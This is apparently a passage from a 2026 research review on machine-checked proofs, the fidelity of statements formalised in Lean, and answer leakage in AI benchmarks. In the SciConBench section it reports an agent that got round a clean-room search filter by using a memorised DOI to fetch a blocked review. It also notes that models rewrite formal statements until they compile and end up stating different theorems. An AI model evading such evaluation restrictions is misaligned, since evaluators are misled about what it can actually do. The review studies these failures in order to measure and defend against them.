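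On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. By the next day, Rubinstein had compiled it, listed its axioms and replayed it through Lean's kernel. He also ran Comparator in its strictest mode, with six kernels, which took five hours, and everything passed. He had to run Comparator without its sandbox, which his cluster doesn't allow, but Sutherland ran the same test with the sandbox and got the same result.

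Claude was involved at almost every stage. It helped find and shorten the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks. But the verdict doesn't depend on Claude's opinion of the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, and kernels by several other authors accepted that file.

In a manuscript dated the day of the release, J. L. Nielsen objected that the proof is invalid because some of the conditions inside it are vacuously true, meaning that they hold for everything. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) responds with an independent build and an audit of what the theorems depend on.

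The objection fails even if Nielsen is right about those conditions. Suppose a lemma shows that some number is "good", and the author has defined "good" so that every number qualifies. The lemma is then uninformative but still true, and the kernel would reject any later step that needed a stronger property. An empty definition in the final statement would be a serious problem, but that statement uses Mathlib's definitions.

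### What people had to judge about Yang–Mills

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to certify because experts had already agreed on its formal statement. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of a result that had no agreed formal statement. The proof shows that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", asks for a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

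OpenAI took the proof to a panel of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the Lean proof with the informal account.

An existence theorem needs this kind of scrutiny because it shows only that something has the listed properties. For example, a proof that a number greater than 10 exists doesn't show that a prime greater than 10 exists. Similarly, the usual general axioms for a quantum field theory are not enough to identify Yang–Mills theory, because a theory of particles that never interact can also satisfy them.

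The committee found a problem of this kind. By their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues had concluded that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Checking the proof with a kernel could not have revealed this weakness, because the original theorem was correct as stated.

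They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Proof checkers do not test for missing credit. A Lean file can record which library theorems a proof uses, but not where its ideas came from or who deserves credit for them.

The committee withheld the proof during the review, which caused controversy. Its members still think a short, fixed delay is useful because readers then get the proof together with an account of what it establishes, but they accept that a group like theirs shouldn't set that policy for itself. On November 25 they released everything else they had received from OpenAI, marked as unassessed.

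### Does anyone understand the proof?

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) points out that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was certified before anyone had a complete account that people could read. Reading the original proof at one line per second, without stopping, would take more than six months. The short version would take 21 hours, though nobody could follow it at that speed.

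A computer-checked proof can be useful to people who don't understand it. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a checked proof of the hypothesis would let mathematicians drop that assumption without knowing how the proof works. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and by that standard a checked proof provides most of what matters.

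But mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, partly because the ideas may help with other problems. Rubinstein has started writing an explanation for the zeta function with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 265-page draft of November 22 derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Readers can see the outline of the argument but still have to rely on the Lean code for its core.

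The gap may close quickly. A formal proof is easier to simplify than an ordinary one, because a computer can confirm after every change that the proof still works. This let a team cut a proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 within days without worrying that they had broken it. A shorter proof is not always clearer, though. Sernau and colleagues also published a "readable" edition, which is about four times as long as the compact one.

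A proof checker's kernel cannot check whether mathematicians understand a proof. A good test of understanding would be whether they can use the proof's ideas to prove something new, or explain why its method works on this problem and fails on a similar one.

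## Can the theorems in ordinary papers be turned into checkable form?

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge released the proof in November 2026. But most theorems exist only in ordinary mathematical writing, so someone has to translate both the theorem and its proof, a process called formalisation, before a kernel can check them. Formalising one paper by hand can take weeks, so researchers have started to give the work to language models.

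### From a paper to a proof

The system that Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Paper2Lean* is typical:

1. A parser turns the PDF into text. A language model lists the definitions, assumptions, lemmas and theorems, and records which of them depend on which.
2. For each item, an agent searches Mathlib for the definitions it needs and writes any that are missing.
3. The agent writes the formal statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof.
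4. Lean compiles the statement.
5. A second agent compares the statement with the paper. If the meaning has changed, a third agent repairs it and the second checks it again.
6. Other agents plan and write the proof until no `sorry` remains and the kernel accepts it.

In step 4, Lean compiles a statement if it is well formed, meaning that every symbol has a definition and the parts fit together. "2 + 2 = 5" compiles because both sides are numbers, even though it can't be proved. Compiling therefore doesn't establish statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original theorem. The kernel's check in step 6 doesn't establish it either.

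Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the difference on 227 statements from university textbooks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each statement that compiled was faithful, except that GPT-5.2 alone judged the last two systems in the table:

| System | Compiled | Compiled and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89% | 56% |
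| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% |

Giving GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages raised the share of its statements that compiled by 66 percentage points, but the share that were faithful to the original rose by only 36 points. A model that keeps rewriting a statement until it compiles can end up stating a different theorem.

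For the two newest models, most of the judge's rejections were probably wrong. Two stronger models reviewed the 54 statements that the judge, GPT-5.2, had rejected and found translation errors in only four. The cause is the same base-rate problem that affects error checkers. Suppose a judge misjudges 10% of faithful statements and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are unfaithful, it correctly rejects 270 and wrongly rejects 70, so 79% of its rejections are right. If only 10 are unfaithful, it correctly rejects 9 and wrongly rejects 99, so only 8% are right. But nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted from the two newest models, so these models' true error rate is unknown. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

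### How a statement loses its meaning

Just as Mathlib gives the zeta function a value at 1, Lean gives a value to arithmetic that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, which makes 2 − 3 equal to 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. Both conventions can change the meaning of a careless statement:

```
example (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a := sorry
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := sorry
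```

The first statement is false, although it looks like school arithmetic. If a is 2 and b is 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3 instead of 2, so no valid proof can replace the `sorry`. Adding the condition b ≤ a, or using integers, makes the statement true.

The second statement is that some real number x has a reciprocal of zero. No such number exists in ordinary mathematics, but Lean defines the reciprocal of 0 as 0, so the statement is easy to prove with x = 0. Adding the condition x ≠ 0 makes it false, as it is in ordinary mathematics.

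Similar mistakes occur in practice. One textbook statement that Zhang and colleagues used is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the "inverse" of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The formal version is therefore false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets its conditions but doesn't contain the identity. One of the three human reviewers and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave this translation 10 out of 10.

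*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 formal statements, 1,642 of them open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics, and about 87% of the mistakes arose in translation into formal language. For example, one definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was trivially true.

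Sometimes the original problem is wrong. Problem 728 in a well-known online list of Paul Erdős's problems takes two positive constants, ε and C. As first written, it asks for whole numbers a, b and n that meet three conditions:

- a and b are both greater than εn.
- a + b is greater than n + C log n.
- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!.

If ε is less than 1, a = b = n works for any large enough n, because both products are then n! × n!. Erdős presumably wanted a harder problem, so the corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, where C′ is a second constant. This rules out a = b = n when n is large.

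Problem 124 got more attention. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, proved it in Lean without human help. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, explained in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Erdős had posed two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, and without it the problem follows from a known result. The proof is correct, but it appears to leave open the harder question from the original 1996 paper.

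### How to test fidelity

Even a faithful translation of a theorem into formal language changes definitions, splits arguments and adds lemmas, so comparing it with the source word for word doesn't work. A tester has to decide which changes alter the theorem. Khaitan, Ortega and Arora (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, collected 4,076 differences between sources and their formal versions from 832 Lean projects.

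Expert reading is the usual standard. The experts who built the benchmark in *FormalTCS* (2026), on theoretical computer science, revised 31% of the formal theorem statements but only 15% of the formal proofs. These measured rates come from different material and different stages of review, so they can't be ranked against each other:

| Statements | Stage of the check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *FormalTCS* | While experts built the benchmark | Experts revised 31% |
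| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with all tools | Before any correction | At least 24% compiled but were unfaithful |
| *Formal Conjectures*, sample of 100 | After human review | At least 14% unfaithful |
| Bai and colleagues | Before human correction | About 5% unfaithful |

Only three of the 14 unfaithful statements in *Formal Conjectures* were weaker than intended. Weaker statements are the most dangerous kind because a prover could get credit for proving an easier theorem. Four others were impossible to prove, and the remaining seven had changed only slightly.

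Experts also disagree with one another. Zhang and colleagues had three people review 59 statements, and pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of them. A rule that accepted a statement only if it compiled and both language models approved it matched the majority of reviewers on 54 of the 59. The rule accepted 46 statements, and the majority considered 44 of those faithful. Two cheap model judges can therefore do much of the sorting, though they may make some of the same mistakes.

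In back-translation, one model turns the formal statement into prose without seeing the original, and another compares that prose with the original. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) presents Theo, a system that does this and also compares the formal statement directly with the original. Theo first deletes the comments from the code, because a comment can describe the intended theorem even when the code doesn't match it.

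Back-translation can hide an error if the model describes what the author probably meant. It might render `a - b + b = a` as "subtracting b and adding it back gives a", which sounds right. *SemantEq* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yousefzadeh and Cao that found large disagreement between a back-translation judge and human reviewers.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds another step, in which a model translates the prose back into formal language and software tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. In an experiment on rules rather than theorems, rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as those that passed. But if the first translation drops a condition, the two formal versions may both lack it and still pass the test.

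The strictest method is to prove that the new statement and a trusted formal version imply each other. But any two true theorems imply each other, because each can be proved without using the other. "The sum of two even numbers is even" would therefore count as equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. To rule this out, the test has to restrict the proofs, and Zhang and colleagues required the proof in each direction to use the statement it assumes. Their software proved 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations equivalent and couldn't settle the rest. A proof of equivalence is thus strong evidence that a translation is faithful, but failure to find one is little evidence that it isn't. Most new theorems also have no trusted formal version to compare with.

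Provers can also help by trying to prove or disprove a statement before anyone relies on it. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* regularly run Google DeepMind's AlphaProof on the collection, and most of its successes expose a faulty statement. Theo tests each new definition by trying to prove simple facts about it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that checks for false statements can't catch a true statement that is the wrong theorem.

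### Whole papers, and what they cost

The early benchmarks in this field, miniF2F (school competitions) and ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics), are now mainly history. Provers routinely solve more than 99% of miniF2F. Researchers have since moved on to books and papers:

| Project | Material | Cost | Human check of the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloeckle and colleagues | 340 definitions and theorems from a 500-page textbook | About $100,000 | Spot checks |
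| Soltani Moakhar and colleagues | Main theorems of seven papers | $438 to $4,527 per paper | Experts read the main statements |
| Bai and colleagues | 20 papers on optimisation | 11 to 275 million tokens per paper | Two experts per paper |

Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, ran about 30,000 Claude 4.5 Opus agents over one week. The cost came to $200 a page, which they think is close to what human experts would charge. They expect better organisation could cut it by a factor of three to ten. The dollar figures for the seven papers are list prices for the computing, but Soltani Moakhar and colleagues paid about $1,200 in total for six months of a flat-rate subscription.

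All 20 of Bai and colleagues' projects compiled without a `sorry`. Their per-paper results add up to 473 faithful items out of 497, although they give the total as 494, which is the number of Lean files. Four papers accounted for 21 of the 24 errors. One error involved a remark that a system's trajectory converges if a certain property holds. The formal version, which the checking agent had approved, assumed the property and concluded the same property, so its proof was a single word.

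A 95% success rate is impressive for whole papers, but all 20 papers came from one area of optimisation, and the team had already built a supporting library for that area. Results would probably be worse in a field without such a library.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that asks a paper's author whenever a statement has more than one sensible reading. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, on estimating the effects of treatments during extreme events, five of the seven results did not hold as printed. For example, the system constructed a case in which the paper's main formula gives 3/2 when the correct value is 3/4. The developers agreed to weaker versions, and Lean now accepts proofs of all seven results.

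That one paper also needed 94 clarifications, such as whether an inequality holds for both treatments, and raised four further points that only the authors could settle. A model working alone would have had to guess, and a wrong guess could have led to a valid proof of something the authors never meant.

### Does a formal proof vindicate the printed one?

Formalising a paper can expose a mistake in its published proof. While working on a combinatorics paper from the STOC conference, Theo found a counterexample to one of its lemmas. The main theorem may still be true, but it depends on a bound whose published proof doesn't work, so Theo had to assume that bound as an axiom.

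A prover can also repair a mistake without anyone noticing. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof that relied on a map sending different inputs to different outputs, and Aristotle formalised the result. The authors later noticed that the map sometimes sent two inputs to the same output. They translated the Lean proof back into prose and found that Aristotle had replaced the map with one that worked.

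This helps establish the theorem but is awkward for a referee, who also wants to know whether the printed argument is right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) suggests that prompts or training that explicitly reward a model for preserving gaps and errors might help. A simpler remedy is to require a list of every place where the formal proof departs from the paper.

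### Grading the proof in prose

A language model can also grade the proof without formalising it, which is far cheaper. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, GPT-5.5 reviewed a paper for about 30 cents, while the cheapest of the seven papers that Theo formalised cost $438.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports some of the best agreement between an automatic grader and human experts. Both marked 840 solutions by 14 models to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their average grades for each model had a correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. However, errors on individual proofs can cancel out in these averages, so a grader could rank the models almost perfectly and still be wrong about many single proofs. The paper recommends keeping human checks on individual results.

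Olympiad proofs are also easier to grade than research proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that graders improve when they have a marking scheme for the specific problem, and a new theorem doesn't come with one.

Combining several graders helps, but the voting rule matters. Suppose three graders each pass 90% of correct proofs and 20% of flawed ones, and make their mistakes independently:

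| Rule | Correct proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 90% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 73% | 0.8% |

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found the same trade-off in practice, with unanimity giving higher precision but lower recall than a majority vote. The best cheap open models agreed with experts on pass or fail as well as the leading commercial models did, at 1–10% of the cost. Real graders often make the same mistakes as one another, so voting helps less than the table shows.

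The typical missed error is a false step that looks routine. In the earlier example of the dual Banach spaces paper, a single model call accepted a plausible but false claim that the Paper Assistant Tool later refuted. ChatGPT's faulty map is the same kind of error. Theo's prose critic looks for inferences that need an unstated assumption, skipped cases, and appeals to a "standard argument" that proves less than the author needs.

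Prose grading and formalisation catch different problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) and a thread in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2026) discuss 200 AI-written solutions to Erdős problems that Google DeepMind had people grade. The graders found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 meaningfully answered the question. Lean would have rejected the flawed arguments, but it could have accepted all 50 technically correct solutions that didn't meaningfully answer the question. A sensible order would be to run a cheap grader on every proof, have an expert read the formal statement of the main theorem, and only then write the full formal proof.

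### What is hard to translate

The most common obstacle is a missing definition. In November 2025, Kevin Buzzard pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, couldn't yet be stated in Mathlib. The conjecture equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve, and Mathlib included a definition of elliptic curves but not of either quantity. Conjectures about integer sequences are much less likely to have this problem, as *OEIS Open* (2026) argues, because they mostly need only integers and elementary operations.

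A model can write the missing definition itself, but an error in it affects everything that depends on it. Gloeckle and colleagues' agents had to define a procedure for rearranging tables of numbers, which the textbook explains over five pages with examples and drawings. They wrote two versions, and both were wrong. Other agents went on proving lemmas that happened to hold for the faulty versions.

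A proof also takes much more work to formalise when it relies on theorems that Mathlib lacks. An OpenAI model's solution to an Erdős problem about distances between points in the plane took 18 pages of prose. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, one formal version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result missing from Mathlib. Theo formalised the same theorem in 14,831 lines by assuming two cited results as axioms. This is reasonable, since referees rarely recheck cited work either, but someone has to confirm that each axiom matches its source.

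Heuristic and numerical arguments don't contain a proof to translate. One of the seven papers showed only by calculation that a certain bound always increases, so Soltani Moakhar and colleagues left that claim out. Another paper's main contribution was a fast learning algorithm, but they formalised only the theorem behind it. A paper described as having a Lean proof may therefore have one for only some of its claims.

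Lean cannot check empirical premises. The paper on extreme events assumes that large shocks follow a particular kind of probability distribution. Lean can confirm that the estimates converge under this assumption, but testing whether floods or market crashes follow such a distribution requires data.

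## How much of a score comes from leaked answers?

A proof assistant's kernel accepts a valid proof even if a model copied it from a textbook, and the theorem is still proved. For most other checks, it matters where the answer came from, because a model that has already seen a result hasn't predicted it.

Data leakage is any route by which a tested system gets the answer other than by the reasoning under test. These are the main routes:

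| Route | Usual remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The paper was in the model's training data | Test only on papers that appeared after the knowledge cutoff | Cutoffs are approximate, and each new model has a later one |
| A search finds the paper, or a later one that cites it | Block later documents and pages that contain the answer | Some leaks get through, and the filter may also block useful evidence |
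| The wording of the question gives away the result | Word true and false claims alike, or alter the evidence instead of the claim | Nobody can list every possible hint |

### What one filter can change

Matter-of-Fact, the materials science benchmark, shows how much search can affect a score. When Jansen and colleagues limited the search to papers older than each claim's source, o4-mini was right on 71% of the claims. Removing the date limit raised this to 90%, eliminating about two-thirds of the errors, and including the source paper itself raised it to 96%. The date limit determines whether the test measures prediction or reading, so a developer who forgot it could report 90% as a success at predicting experiments.

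The leak helped strong models more than weak ones. Without the date limit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 71% to 87%, while GPT-4o-mini rose only from 68% to 76%. Even with the whole source paper, GPT-4o-mini scored 71%. o4-mini's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 3 points with the date limit to 14 without it, mostly because o4-mini was better at using the answer once it had found it.

The filter seems to have worked, because o4-mini scored 71% both with and without the limited search. If the filter had let many answers through, the search should have raised the model's accuracy.

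### Did the models remember the papers?

To test for memorised answers, which no search filter can block, Jansen and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on claims from before and after its knowledge cutoff, without any search. The margins of error in this table follow from the numbers of claims:

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1% of 3,236 | 66.4% of 5,124 | −0.3 ± 2.1 |
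| o4-mini | 69.4% of 5,168 | 70.5% of 3,192 | −1.1 ± 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2% of 6,130 | 66.1% of 2,230 | +1.1 ± 2.3 |

For o4-mini, the standard error of the difference is √(0.694 × 0.306 / 5,168 + 0.705 × 0.295 / 3,192) = 0.0103, which gives a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.0103, or 2.0 points. The observed difference is −1.1 points, so the true difference plausibly lies between −3.1 and +0.9 points. Jansen and colleagues conclude that memorised papers play no significant role, and the figures appear to rule out a large one.

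The margins are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if the claims were independent. The claims come from only 500 papers, about 17 from each, and all the claims from one paper may be easy for a model. If the results for two claims from the same paper have a correlation of just 0.05, the margin for o4-mini grows to about 2.7 points.

A bigger problem is that newer claims may be easier or harder to guess than older ones, because research topics change. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes a similar comparison for GPT-4.1, whose score was 0.016 higher before the cutoff (interval −0.053 to +0.085). The paper warns that such an interval can't show how large the effect of leakage could be when the two groups differ in other ways.

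Older and newer questions can differ in difficulty by enough to hide the effect of leaked answers. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,643 questions that o4-mini had written from mathematics and physics papers. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs. Memory can't explain higher scores on papers the models hadn't seen, so the newer questions were probably somewhat easier. A difference of that size could hide a leak that raised scores on the older questions by two points.

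The form of the question matters too. When Zhang and colleagues blanked out words in abstracts and asked models to fill them in, accuracy was usually lower on papers published after the cutoff. The drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points for three older models tested on papers from an earlier benchmark. For three newer models, including o4-mini, it was 0.7 to 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a language model rewords a text, other models no longer recognise the source.

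A language model also wrote the claims in Matter-of-Fact, so the flat result there doesn't show that the papers were missing from the training data. Even if the papers were included, they may have done little to raise scores, because a model may not connect a reworded claim with a paper it has seen.

The simplest solution is to count only claims from after a model's cutoff. o4-mini was right on 70.5% of these, and GPT-5.1 scored 68% when Mohammadi and colleagues gave it only such claims. A score near 70% therefore doesn't seem to depend on remembered papers, though some results may have circulated before the cutoff in a preprint, an abstract or someone else's summary.

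### Better tests of memory

Giving the same questions to models with different cutoffs removes the problem of unequal difficulty. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) does this with forecasting questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff was in January 2025, had a much better score of 0.136, even though it was supposed to answer as if the outcomes were unknown.

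The paper treats this as strong evidence of leakage, but DeepSeek-V3.2 might simply be better at forecasting. Comparing the two models on questions from after both cutoffs would show how far apart they are when neither could have seen the answers in training. Matter-of-Fact could support the same test. By subtraction, 1,932 of its claims fall between the cutoffs of GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, and another 962 between those of o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If having the answers in training data helps, the model with the later cutoff should have an unusually large lead on those claims.

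Another approach is to test whether models recognise the studies. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, compared language models' answers in psychology experiments with people's, then showed the models the experimental materials and asked for the title of the source paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175 titles correctly, Gemini 3 Flash named 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 named five. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match the human data better when its guess was closer to the real title, but the correlation was only 0.11 and not statistically significant.

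This rules out a strong link but not a modest one. The reported p-value implies about 150 data points, so the true correlation could be as high as about 0.26. Recalling a title is also a poor measure of what a model knows, because the model may have learned the result from a textbook or news story without seeing the paper's title.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) looks for leaks in the model's reasoning instead. It splits the reasoning into separate claims, determines when each became known, and measures how much each influenced the prediction. This method can expose a leak in a single answer, which comparing averages can't, but it can only find knowledge that the model writes down.

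### Why date filters leak

Many forecasting tests let the model search the web but use the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked how well this works on 393 forecasting questions about world events. Google's filter let through at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that gave the answer outright for 41%. For DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

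Later information got through in several ways:

- Someone updated an old page. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article had a sidebar with new headlines, one of which answered the question.
- A page carried the wrong date. One "last updated" in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A page left something out. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

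El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages from the Google search to the open model gpt-oss-120b. With pages free of later information, its Brier score was 0.24, barely better than always predicting 50%. With the pages that leaked most, it was 0.11. They used only questions for which the search had found the answer, so the effect on a whole test would be smaller. If the same improvement applied to 41% of questions, the average score would fall by about 0.05, to 0.19. That would meet the Center for Open Science's target of 0.20 for replication forecasts, without any improvement in forecasting.

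Research papers change less than web pages, so a date filter on a paper index, like the one in Matter-of-Fact, should leak less than one on a web search. For the web, El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of pages saved before the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the order of results can still leak answers, because a search engine may rank old pages using later information. For example, a search for possible causes of a disease, limited to pages from 2023, might put an obscure paper first because it turned out to be right in 2025.

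A model with unrestricted web access can also find the test itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents answering questions from public medical exams. On the MedMCQA benchmark, the agent came across the answers to about 24% of the questions. It answered about 97% of those correctly, compared with 84% of the questions for which its search found only links to sites that might host the test.

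A leak raises a score by roughly the share of questions that leak multiplied by the gain in accuracy on those questions. For MedMCQA that gives 24% × 13 points, or about 3 points, in line with the maximum of 4% that Wang and colleagues report across their benchmarks. Exam scores rise little because the model could already answer most of the questions without search. In Matter-of-Fact, the model was much less accurate without search and the answer to nearly every claim was available, so search added 19 points.

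### Blocking the answer in SciConBench

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark built around this problem. Its more than 9,000 questions come from the systematic reviews of Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. An agent must search the web for studies and write its own conclusion. A language model then splits the agent's conclusion and the reviewers' into single facts and compares them. Precision falls when the agent's facts contradict the review or aren't supported by it, and recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent covered.

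The agent works in what Jung and colleagues call a clean room. All its searches pass through software that removes Cochrane's own sites, any result with "Cochrane" or the review's title in its heading, and anything published after the review. It also blocks any page whose text contains "Cochrane" or the title. The effect on the factual F1 was large:

| System | No search | Unrestricted search | Search with the answer blocked |
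|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |

o3-deep-research was the best agent in the original test. For GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, blocking the answer removed nearly all of the benefit of searching, so most of that benefit had probably come from finding the review. GPT-5.1 did worse with the restricted search than with none.

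Part of the drop may occur because the filter also hides the many good medical papers that mention Cochrane. In a sample of 150 search results and pages, about 7% of what the filter blocked was harmless, and it caught about 97% of the leaks. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news stories about a review. Agents also find new ways around the filter. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a memorized DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) to fetch a review's text from another database, until Jung and colleagues closed that gap.

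Scores have risen since the original test. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol reached an F1 of 0.411 in the clean room, and the six other recent models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. A true statement lowers precision if the review doesn't contain it, so a long answer can score badly without being wrong, and a score of 0.411 doesn't mean that 41% of the conclusions were right. Jung and colleagues confirmed that a high score is possible, since the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95.

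The clean room blocks only what an agent finds by searching, so the benchmark also needs reviews that weren't in the models' training data. The September test used 185 reviews published since July 2025. Many of them may have been in the training data of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, because *BioStudyBench* (2026) gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2026. SciConBench (2026) adds new reviews every month and reports results for each month's reviews separately, so users can look only at results for reviews published after a model's cutoff.

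### When the question gives the answer away

Jansen and colleagues told the model that wrote their claims to avoid giveaway wording, but some may remain. One reason to suspect this is that o4-mini's accuracy rose from 62% to 71% on true claims and from 54% to 70% on false ones when they added 20 worked examples to the prompt. Twenty examples are too few to teach a model much materials science, but they could show it what this benchmark's false claims tend to look like.

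The examples may instead have made the task clearer. Without them, o4-mini was right on only 47% of quantitative claims, slightly worse than guessing, which suggests it had misunderstood something. The other two models gained only a point or two from the examples. Researchers could settle the question by replacing every material and number in the claims with a placeholder. A model that still did better than 50% would be relying on the wording.

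When a model has a paper to check a claim against, a test can avoid this problem by altering the evidence instead of the claim, as SciClaimEval does. This doesn't help with forecasts, where the model sees only the claim. A question can also reveal a result without odd wording. In the SCORE reruns, even the abstract-only version of the task included the original finding.

### Answers that nobody has published

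The safest tests use answers that weren't available anywhere when the model was trained. The easiest way to do this is to use very recent papers, but their dates need careful checking. BioStudyBench uses only papers that first became public after June 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models it tests. Its developers dated each paper by its earliest appearance, including on preprint servers, and dropped 95 candidates that had earlier preprints.

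Such a benchmark also goes out of date. SciPredict asks models to predict experimental outcomes. Scale Labs built it from papers that appeared online after March 31, 2025. All eight models in BioStudyBench have cutoffs of September 2025 or later, so any of them could have trained on a SciPredict paper from spring 2025. If researchers keep using the same questions, each new model may score higher partly because its training data contain more of the answers. *WorldReasoner* (2026) reports this pattern in forecasting, where models with recent cutoffs look artificially strong unless the developers remove questions that opened before the cutoff.

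Newly written claims, like those in SFBench, have no source paper that could be in the model's training data, but their reference answers are only expert opinions. Unpublished results avoid both problems, because they are actual findings that shouldn't be in the training data. The Predicting Replicability Challenge used unpublished results, as did Wen and colleagues in a test on 33 comparisons. These are the most reassuring tests of prediction in this field, and their scores are often modest, which may be a sign that leaked answers raise scores on other tests. But they are small, and researchers can use each set of results only once before it becomes public. Results may also have leaked through a conference talk or a draft. Forecasting outcomes that nobody knows yet rules out such leaks, but researchers have to wait for the answers.

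### Does leakage change which model is best?

A leak that helps every model equally raises all the scores but doesn't change the ranking. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested whether this happens in practice. They compared the accuracy of 47 public models on the original questions from four well-known benchmarks with their accuracy on paraphrases, since a model that had memorised a question should do better on the original wording.

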